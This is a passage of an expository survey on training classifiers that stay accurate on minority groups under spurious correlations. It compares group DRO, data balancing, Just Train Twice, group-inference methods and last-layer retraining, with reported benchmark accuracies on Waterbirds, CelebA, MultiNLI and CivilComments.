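Regularization alone made ordinary training worse on the image tasks. A strongly regularized network can't fit every training example, and ordinary training sacrifices the smallest groups because their errors barely affect the average loss. With the strong penalty, ordinary training misclassified about two-thirds of the worst group in Waterbirds, even in the training data. Group DRO prevents this by increasing the weight on a poorly fitted group until the network fits it. Because the penalty also makes it harder to memorize individual pictures, most of what the network learns about the minority groups also holds for new pictures.

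The cost in average accuracy was small. With early stopping, group DRO scored between 0.6 and 2.8 points below ordinary training on average.

Two results in the table fit this account less well. The first is on Waterbirds, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% under standard settings, although Sagawa and colleagues wrote that it brought no improvement under those settings. Both networks fitted every training example, so how a network reaches a perfect fit can evidently affect how well it generalizes. The second is on MultiNLI, where only early stopping helped. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths on the language model BERT, and none improved its worst-group accuracy.

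### Adjusting for group size

Even a strongly regularized network overfits small groups more than large ones, so groups with the same training loss end up with different test losses. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and the strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest.

To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added a term to each group's loss that depends on the number of training examples in the group, $n_g$:

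$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The researcher tunes the constant C. The square root comes from standard bounds on overfitting, which shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. On Waterbirds, the best value was C = 2. This adds 2/√56 ≈ 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 2/√3,498 ≈ 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land, so the two adjusted losses are equal only when the training loss for waterbirds on land is 0.23 lower.

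The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps between groups were more even, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Raising C to 4 on Waterbirds overcorrected, so the network did better on the small groups and worse on the large ones. The adjustment would have no effect in ordinary training, because adding a constant to an average does not change which parameters minimize it.

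### Comparison with fixed weights

Importance weighting is an older and simpler way to make rare examples count for more. It multiplies each example's loss by a fixed number, usually chosen to make the training data resemble the expected test data. To give the four Waterbirds groups equal influence, each waterbird on land would count 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Group DRO also weights the groups, so one might expect some fixed set of weights to achieve the same result.

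For convex losses such weights exist, as Sagawa and colleagues proved, although finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first. For other losses they may not exist, and a simplified version of the paper's counterexample makes it clear why. Suppose a model has only three possible settings:

| Setting | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

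Setting C has the lowest worst-group loss. If group 1 has weight w and group 2 has weight 1 − w, the weighted loss is 1 − w for A, w for B and 0.6 for C. Since either w or 1 − w is at most 0.5, A or B always has a lower weighted loss than C. This could not happen with a convex loss, because a setting halfway between A and B would have a loss of at most 0.5 on each group, and so a lower worst-group loss than C.

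Sagawa and colleagues then compared the methods on real tasks. For importance weighting they sampled every group equally often, which they call upweighting. They tuned the penalty and the stopping time for each method by worst-group accuracy on validation data, and also tuned the size adjustment for group DRO. The worst-group test accuracies were:

| Task | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
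|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the image tasks, upweighting achieved most of group DRO's improvement over ordinary training. The remaining gap is not much larger than sampling error, given the reported standard deviations of one to three points on each score. The clear evidence for group DRO comes from MultiNLI, where upweighting did slightly worse than ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues think equal sampling put too much emphasis on the rarest group. Some groups are easier to fit than others, and fixed weights can't account for that.

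### Does balancing the data do as well?

Upweighting had worked well on images, so it was unclear how much the adaptive weights were contributing. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared group DRO with two kinds of balancing. Reweighting draws examples from every group equally often, as in upweighting. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest before training, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds.

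They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset and ran each combination five times. Besides the three familiar tasks they used CivilComments, in which a model decides whether an online comment is toxic and the proxy is a mention of a group such as Muslims or women. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
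| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Average | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Group DRO leads on average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three tasks, it averages 81.3%, the same as reweighting, while subsampling averages 82.2%. Subsampling was also about seven times as fast.

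Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that group DRO outperforms balancing on MultiNLI because negation is only a mild proxy there, so a network still has to learn other features to do well. Balancing removes the correlation completely, but subsampling discards more than 95% of the pairs, and reweighting works only with very short training. Group DRO can correct a mild bias without giving up so much data. If they are right, its advantage should reappear on other tasks where the proxy is useful only occasionally, but one dataset is weak evidence for that.

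With ordinary training, Idrissi and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, where Sagawa and colleagues had reported 63.7% and 47.8% after tuning. Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely, varying the learning rate and batch size as well as the penalty and stopping time. Their best setting for Waterbirds used batches of 4 images, compared with 128 in the earlier experiments. Both studies had group labels for the validation data. A large part of the improvement credited to group DRO can therefore come from choosing settings by worst-group accuracy.

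In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, group labels were more useful for choosing a model than for training one. When they chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, which needs no group labels, group DRO's average over the four tasks dropped by 14.9 points, about twice its lead over ordinary training.

The study also confirmed the need for regularization. When the choice was restricted to weakly regularized models that were not stopped early, group DRO lost 10.3 points and reweighting lost 12, but subsampling lost only 1.5. An unregularized classifier that fits all its data depends on the examples nearest the boundary between the classes. Subsampling removes many of these examples, while reweighting keeps them. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that when data has heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common, cutting every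 group to the same size lowers the worst-group error of the widest-margin classifier.

### Why the weights can stop mattering

The experiments left open whether a better way of setting the weights could make regularization unnecessary. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that for some models no weighting scheme of a broad class can do this. Their result covers any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and minimizes the weighted loss, including importance weighting and group DRO, as long as the weights converge and none shrinks to zero.

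The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with a squared loss and more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the example weights affect only the size of the multiples. Suppose there are two training inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with target outputs of 1 and −1, and all three parameters start at zero. No step can change the third parameter, because both inputs are zero there. To fit the data, the first parameter must be 1 and the second −1. The weights affect the path and speed of training, but it ends at (1, −1, 0) whether the second example counts as much as the first or a hundred times as much.

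Zhai and colleagues demonstrated this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, where ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They extended the proof to very wide neural networks trained with a squared loss. As the width grows, the difference between the trained models' outputs disappears.

They also proved that light regularization does not help. If a wide network with a penalty on its weights still reaches a training error below ε, its outputs differ from those of the unpenalized network by at most order √ε. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to visibly worsen the fit. In the digit experiment, the three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1 and different solutions with a penalty of 10. This agrees well with Sagawa and colleagues' earlier results on CelebA.

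The paper's title is broader than its theorems, which describe networks trained for an unlimited time and so don't apply to early stopping. The theorems also allow for strong penalties making a difference, so they don't contradict group DRO's good results with either technique. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that very wide networks may not represent the ones people use. Their case against early stopping is empirical. They note that on more realistic data, methods like group DRO seldom beat ordinary training even when stopped early.

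Another way out is to change the loss function. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, had traced the problem in classification to the shape of the usual logarithmic loss. An example's margin, z, measures how far it lies on the correct side of the boundary. For large margins, the logarithmic loss shrinks exponentially, as $e^{-z}$. Multiplying it by a weight w gives

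$$w \, e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \ln w)}$$

so a weight of 100 has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 100, or 4.6. That matters early in training. But once a network has fitted its data, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing all its margins without limit, and a fixed difference of 4.6 becomes negligible beside them.

Wang and colleagues proposed a loss that shrinks more slowly, such as 1/z, where z is the margin. Suppose a model can increase one example's margin only by reducing another's by the same amount. With the loss 1/z, the best compromise gives an example with a weight of 100 ten times the margin of an example with a weight of 1, however large the margins become. They proved that the final solution for linear classifiers trained with such a loss depends on the weights. In a model of data with rare and common classes, they also found a case where the new loss brings the test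 error towards zero, while the usual loss leaves it at 12.5% or more.

They tested the idea on a 2% sample of CelebA with only 33 blond men, training neural networks without regularization until the networks fitted every example. Weighting had little effect with the usual loss but a clear effect with the new one. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was also 8 points higher with the new loss than with a competing loss designed for unbalanced data. Perfect fitting therefore makes weights useless with the losses that almost everyone uses, but not with every loss. Zhai and colleagues accept this and suggest two other remedies. One is to use losses that require larger margins for smaller groups. The other is to use more data or better pretraining, which changes the solution that training converges to.

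### Group DRO as a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare new methods with group DRO, usually to show what is possible when every training image has a group label. Its scores remain close to the best. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report worst-group accuracies of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA for group DRO, against 90.9% and 90.4% for their own method. Their method is more practical because it needs group labels only for validation data.

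Group DRO scores lower on Waterbirds but higher on CelebA than deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data. *SAGE* (2026) reports 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA for group DRO, and 92.9% and 88.3% for deep feature reweighting. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, with 90.7% and 89.3% for group DRO and 92.1% and 86.9% for deep feature reweighting. They took these figures from earlier papers, so the methods were not all tuned alike.

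The version of group DRO also matters. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) separately compares against an early-stopped version, which it calls the most competitive. Papers often take less care with ordinary training. Jo's and Garg's teams both list it at about 63% on Waterbirds, more than 20 points below what Idrissi and colleagues achieved by tuning it. This low baseline makes every other method look more effective than it may be.

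Group DRO works fairly well with imprecise groups, but recent work has found that it does much worse when class labels are wrong. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender tag in CelebA with a lipstick tag and added four irrelevant attributes, making 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 78.9%. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels at random, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 72.9% on Waterbirds and 66.9% on CelebA. With 30% flipped, it fell to 52.2% and 54.8%, while their own method achieved 85.3% and 78.2%.

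They attribute the drop to group DRO's reliance on the loss, which is high for both mislabelled and informative examples. Group sizes probably make this worse. If the groups are formed from the corrupted labels, flipping 10% of them moves about 350 landbirds into the group for waterbirds on land, which has only about 50 correctly labelled examples. Group DRO would then put its weight on a group of mostly mislabelled examples.

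Another weakness of group DRO is that it protects against changes in the proportions of the groups but not against changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by altering the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds between training and test. Most existing methods lost accuracy on the worst group. The paper extends group DRO to guard against such shifts and reports better results than the original method.

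The hardest test, in Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), used training sets of 800 images with only 8 in each minority group. The study applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the proxy, and its effect varied widely. On tissue slides whose colour depended on the hospital, it raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% in one version of the dataset. On CelebA hair colour, it gained only one to three points. Adding edited copies of the training images that change the proxy but keep the core feature raised the CelebA scores by 14 and 27 points.

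Part of the trouble was choosing the model, because the validation sets had only two images from each minority group, so measured accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On one task, recognizing smiles in portraits with a watermark as the proxy, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with less accurate labels generated automatically. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to unreliable model selection. They also point out that group DRO needs at least some examples from every group, so it can't be used when the proxy matches the label throughout the training data.

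## Can a model be made robust when nobody has labelled the groups?

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Waterbirds came with these labels because its designers chose the backgrounds. On other data, someone has to identify the proxy and check every example for it. For the toxic-comment task, this means recording which groups of people each comment mentions. Researchers have therefore tried to find the minority groups automatically. Most of their methods start with a model that has learned the proxy and use its mistakes to find the examples where the proxy points to the wrong label.

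### Finding minority groups from a model's mistakes

The mistakes of a classifier that looked only at the background would be a complete list of the minority groups. Real networks also make some use of the bird, and Garg and colleagues calculated how much this dilutes the list. Suppose the proxy matches the label on a fraction ρ of the examples, and the model's answer differs from the proxy's on a fraction ε, equally often in every group. The minority groups' share of the mistakes is then

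$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

If ρ is 0.95, minority examples make up 72% of the mistakes when ε is 0.02, but only 17% when ε is 0.2. A network trained until it fits all its data doesn't help, because it makes no mistakes on the training set. The first model therefore has to be one that relies heavily on the proxy and hasn't yet memorized the exceptions.

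### Just Train Twice

The best-known method of this kind is Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues published in 2021. It has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after T passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies. Call this the error set, E.
3. Train a second network on all the data, counting each example in the error set $\lambda$ times.

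The second network minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; (x, y)) \; + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; (x, y))$$

In practice this means putting $\lambda$ copies of each misclassified example into the training set. The researcher has to choose $\lambda$ and T. On Waterbirds, stopping the first network's training after 40 to 60 passes worked well, and stopping much earlier or later gave worse results.

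Liu and colleagues then used the group labels to see what the error set contained. On Waterbirds, it included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Those 49 images made up 19% of the set, so it had about 257 images. If $\lambda$ were 50, waterbirds on land would rise from 1.2% of the training data to about 14%.

More than half of the error set, however, consisted of waterbirds on water, whose background points to the right label. Liu and colleagues think the first network got these wrong because only 23% of the training images are waterbirds. Removing them from the error set lowered the final worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. JTT therefore corrects an imbalance between the classes as well as the correlation with the background. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group gave 86.0%, so it hardly matters which images JTT finds within each group.

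The table compares worst-group accuracies on four tasks.

| Task | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The CivilComments result is weaker evidence than it looks, because simply balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels did about as well as group DRO there.

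An older approach, CVaR DRO, also concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, but it reselects them at every step. It scored 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. Keeping the error set fixed seems important. When Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set every 10 passes, its Waterbirds score fell to 77.1%, but recomputing it every 50 passes did no harm.

### Other substitutes for group labels

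Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, trained two networks side by side, one meant to learn the proxy and the other to avoid it. The first uses a loss whose gradient is the usual one multiplied by $p^q$, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a constant. With q at 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network weights each example by

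$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the losses of the biased and debiased networks. An example with losses of 2.3 and 0.7 gets a weight of 0.77, and one with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 gets 0.09.

Learning from Failure assumes that the proxy is easier to learn than the core feature. Nam and colleagues tested this on coloured digits, where each digit usually had its own colour. Networks trained to name the digit scored 50% on a test set without the correlation, compared with 96% after training on uncorrelated data. Networks trained to name the colour scored almost 100% despite the correlation. When the colour matched the digit in 99.5% of the training images, the method raised accuracy on digits from 35.3% to 63.4%, slightly above group DRO's 59.7%.

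*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) divides the training data into two environments. An environment is a part of the data, such as one hospital's X-rays, in which the proxy may be more or less reliable than elsewhere. EIIL takes a reference model, usually trained in the ordinary way, and searches for the split in which examples with the same model output differ most in their labels from one environment to the other. If the reference model relied only on the background, the best split would put birds in their usual habitat in one environment and the rest in the other. Group DRO can then use the two environments to define its groups. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% using the true groups.

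*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which uses a network's internal features, instead of its mistakes, to infer the groups. It trains a network in the ordinary way, divides each class into clusters of examples with similar features, and runs group DRO on the clusters. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Clustering the features of a separate, pretrained network instead raised the CelebA score to 87.3%, but made results worse on the other datasets.

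The clusters can reveal a group on which a model performs worse, even when retraining on them does not help. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, 48% of the benign images contained a coloured patch, which made those images easy to classify. GEORGE usually separated the benign images without a patch by whether the lesion had needed a biopsy, which the class labels did not record. The original network's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 on the biopsy cases, and retraining on the clusters did not improve it on those cases.

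### Dependence on labelled validation data

JTT and Learning from Failure train without group labels, but Liu and colleagues tuned both methods by choosing T, $\lambda$ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, most of the benefit disappeared. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) later compiled results for tuning without group labels, mostly from earlier papers. The table shows worst-group accuracies from both sources.

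| Task | Method | Tuned with group labels | Tuned without (Liu) | Tuned without (Pezeshki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 71.2% |
| Waterbirds | Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 75.0% |
| Waterbirds | EIIL | 78.7% | – | 64.5% |
| CelebA | JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% | 48.3% |
| CelebA | Learning from Failure | 77.2% | 24.4% | 53.0% |
| CelebA | EIIL | 77.8% | – | 41.7% |

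Without group labels for tuning, every method loses more than 20 points on CelebA, and JTT does no better there than ordinary training. The sources disagree about how much Learning from Failure loses on Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy tended to select weaker regularization and longer training, which let a network memorize the exceptions. If JTT's first network memorizes them, the error set is nearly empty and the second stage amounts to ordinary training.

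The labelled set can be small. JTT still reached 86.9% with 119 validation images from Waterbirds, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. Labelling 119 images takes little work, but whoever labels them must already know that the background is the proxy.

A validation set can also supply information about the groups without group labels. Sohoni and colleagues normally reweighted the Waterbirds validation set to match the training proportions, and chose GEORGE's final network by its accuracy on the worst cluster. When they did not reweight the set, which had each kind of bird equally often on land and water, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.3%. Someone had to know about the backgrounds to balance the set this way, though.

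### Two worlds with the same data

There is also a theoretical limit on these methods. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that inputs and labels alone can't determine which features are core and which are proxies. Their example has two classes of handwritten digits in two colours. The data come from two equally large environments, but the learner sees them mixed together. These two worlds produce identical data:

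- **World A:** shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, and colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- **World B:** colour matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, and shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

The core feature is the one whose relation to the label is stable, which is shape in world A and colour in world B. In both worlds, shape matches the label in 75% of the mixed data and colour matches it in 85%. Shape and colour are also independent given the label, so in both worlds both features match in 63.75% of examples, only colour in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Any algorithm given only the mixed data must therefore give the same answer in both worlds, and that answer will be wrong in one of them.

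Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both versions and tested them on data where the proxy usually pointed to the wrong label:

| Method | World A (shape is core) | World B (colour is core) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization, given the environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Invariant risk minimization trains a model to use features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. It did well in both worlds because it was given each example's environment. EIIL did well only where the easy feature, colour, was the proxy. Creager and colleagues had found the same weakness when they varied the label noise. With little noise, shape predicted the label better than colour, so the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed.

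The theorem extends the example by showing that, for any data-generating process of this kind, another process gives the same distribution but has different core features. A method for inferring groups therefore needs some further information or assumption. Lin and colleagues propose using records that often accompany the data, such as the time or place of collection, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for this to work. JTT, Learning from Failure and EIIL instead assume that the first model will rely on the proxy. This assumption is reasonable on Waterbirds, but people using these methods have to judge whether it holds for their own task.

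### Methods that claim to need no group labels

Some methods are meant to need no group labels for tuning either. GEORGE was an early example. A later one, XRM, by Pezeshki and colleagues, trains two networks on different halves of the data. When one network is confidently wrong about an example from the other half, the algorithm may change that example's label to the network's prediction. Repeating this gradually replaces the original labels with ones that follow the proxy. XRM chooses the settings that change the most labels, then treats any example that either network gets wrong as belonging to the minority. Each example is new to one of the networks, so memorization can't hide the mistakes and training doesn't need to stop early.

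Group DRO averaged 80.4% accuracy on the worst group across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments when it used XRM's groups, and 80.5% when it used human labels. The impossibility result still applies to XRM, as its authors acknowledge. On two sets of coloured digits where colour was the core feature, XRM followed by group DRO scored 40% and 57%, while ordinary training scored 75% and 85%.

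*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) replaces the proxy with the predictions of a linear classifier fitted to a pretrained network's features. Suppose 95% of the images this classifier labels "waterbird" are waterbirds. When the final network trains on one of those images, the method adds ln 0.95 = −0.05 to its "waterbird" score and ln 0.05 = −3.0 to its "landbird" score. These additions account for what the linear classifier can predict, so the network has to learn the rest from other features. The method removes the additions at test time. It chooses the settings that maximise the lowest validation accuracy across combinations of true label and linear-classifier prediction. Its worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA.

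*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses a model's uncertainty to identify where the model relies too much on the proxy. Jo and colleagues also tested their 2026 reweighting method without group labels, and its score on Waterbirds fell only from 90.9% to 89.3%. But they chose its settings by average accuracy on the balanced validation set, where half the images are from minority groups. They say the result depends on the validation data resembling the test data.

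Published comparisons may also give these methods information that a user would not have. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* uses true worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method, including those designed to work without group labels.

Garg and colleagues' 2026 method, neural classification trees, keeps the inferred groups as part of the finished model. It first trains a network for one to three passes. Within each class, it sends the examples the network got right to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" one. This makes four branches for Waterbirds. The network then learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and the method can split the branches again if that helps. A new image gets the class of whichever branch scores highest, so the model also indicates whether the image resembles the easy or the hard examples.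 On Waterbirds, 82% of landbirds on water and 74% of waterbirds on land ended up in the hard branches.

The table compares its worst-group accuracy with those of GEORGE and ExMap, which clusters maps of the image regions that influenced a network's decisions. Garg and colleagues classify all three as using no group labels for training or validation.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
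| GEORGE | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| ExMap | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Neural classification trees | 88.0% | 86.1% |

Garg and colleagues tuned the method using the lowest validation accuracy among the groups that the branches define. During training, this measure had a rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy of 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on CelebA. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced, which may help, but the CelebA set has roughly the same proportions as the training data, so the CelebA correlation is better evidence that the method can work without hidden information about the groups.

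The method still assumes that minority examples are harder to learn. Garg and colleagues also tested it on separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with most of the 8s removed from the training data. Ordinary training already classified the rare 8s well, so difficulty did not reliably indicate which examples were rare. The rank correlation fell to 0.43, and the method reached 93.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training.

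## Does the network fail to learn the intended feature, or only fail to use it?

The methods described so far retrain the whole network. That is necessary if ordinary training never taught the network to recognize the bird. But if the network can recognize the bird and just gives the background too much weight, a much smaller correction should be enough. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that retraining only the last layer works about as well as group DRO on the standard benchmarks.

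### Refitting the last layer

In an image classifier such as ResNet-50, a series of layers turns the picture into 2,048 numbers, called features, and a final linear layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a simpler network had one feature for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land, and ordinary training gave them weights of 2 and 3. A waterbird on land would score 2 − 3 = −1, and the network would label it a landbird. With weights of 4 and 1, the same features would give a score of 4 − 1 = 3 and the right label.

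Deep feature reweighting looks for better weights in this way:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new final layer by logistic regression on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the validation data. On Waterbirds this gave 133 images per group, or 532 in all. A linear classifier with almost four times as many features as examples overfits easily, so they added a penalty that sets many of the weights to exactly zero. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. The worst-group accuracies on the four usual tasks were:

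| Task | Ordinary training | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell by about four points on the two image tasks. The method needs group labels only for the validation data, but it uses them for training, whereas most competing methods use them only for tuning. A balanced set is useful even without the training set. When Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network on the balanced validation images alone, it reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, about four points below deep feature reweighting on each task.

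### What the frozen features contain

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the network on the same birds against a plain grey background to see what ordinary training had taught it about birds. They varied how often the background matched the bird in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
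| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On images without misleading backgrounds, even the network trained with no exceptions to the correlation recognized birds almost as well as one trained without the correlation. But in the last row, a network trained for this task only on images with grey backgrounds scored just 75.2% on ordinary images, so backgrounds can cause errors even when the network has had no chance to associate them with the label.

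The same thing happened when the task was to identify the background and the bird was the proxy. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% with the bird removed.

Those networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. A stricter test used networks trained from scratch on Dominoes images, which Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. The top half of each image was a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the proxy. The bottom half determined the label and came from one of three pairs of classes (7 or 9, coat or dress, car or truck). When the top digit always matched the label during training, the networks had 0% worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues then used group-balanced data to train a linear probe on the frozen features to classify the bottom half. For the 7s and 9s, the probe reached about 99% worst-group accuracy.

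This network misclassified every image in the worst group, even though its activations contained enough information to classify nearly all of them correctly. A probe can therefore recover a feature that the network does not use. Testing whether a network uses a feature requires changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes.

A probe can succeed even if the network did not learn the feature for the task. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the upper digit alone, so they could learn nothing about the lower half, and fitted the same probes. These scored 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. When the digit always matched the label, networks trained on the full images clearly beat the control only on the 7s and 9s. The high score on clothing shows mainly that features learned for digits are also useful for coats and dresses. When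 the digit matched 99% or 95% of the time, the networks trained on full images beat the control on all three versions, so one exception in a hundred was enough for them to learn the core feature.

### What group DRO improves

If ordinary training already produces good features, group DRO may work mainly by improving the weights in the final layer. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) tested this by refitting the last layer of networks trained in different ways. Before refitting, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Across all the paper's datasets, no robust training method still beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after refitting. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that their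 final layers were already close to optimal.

This also helps explain why group DRO needed regularization. Izmailov and colleagues found that early stopping and strong penalties on large weights mostly affect how the last layer weights the features, and have little effect on the quality of the features. Of all the settings they tried on CelebA, ordinary training with no penalty gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was refit and the highest afterward.

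The choice of network mattered much more than the choice of training method. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that those with higher average accuracy on the training distribution also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer. ConvNext, a newer image network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, did best, with worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after ordinary training and refitting.

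Pretraining makes Waterbirds poor evidence about what networks learn when a proxy is available. Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and it scored 88.2%. Further training on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%. The larger version of ImageNet includes many of the bird species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning. Waterbirds results show that ordinary training leaves existing bird features intact, but not that it would create them.

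CelebA provides better evidence that the network learns the intended feature. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network from random parameters, it reached 85.0% accuracy on its worst group after refitting, so it must have learned about hair colour from the biased data. The same experiment on Waterbirds gave only 53.9%, probably because 4,795 images are too few to learn visual features from scratch.

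### Features that carry both signals

Refitting the last layer can change the weight of each feature but cannot split a feature that responds to both the object and the proxy. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, traced this kind of mixing to a standard averaging step in image networks. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each feature, one for each region of the picture, and the network averages the grid into a single number. If the same feature responds to a truck in the lower half and a digit in the upper half, the average combines the two responses, and no choice of weights in the last layer can separate them.

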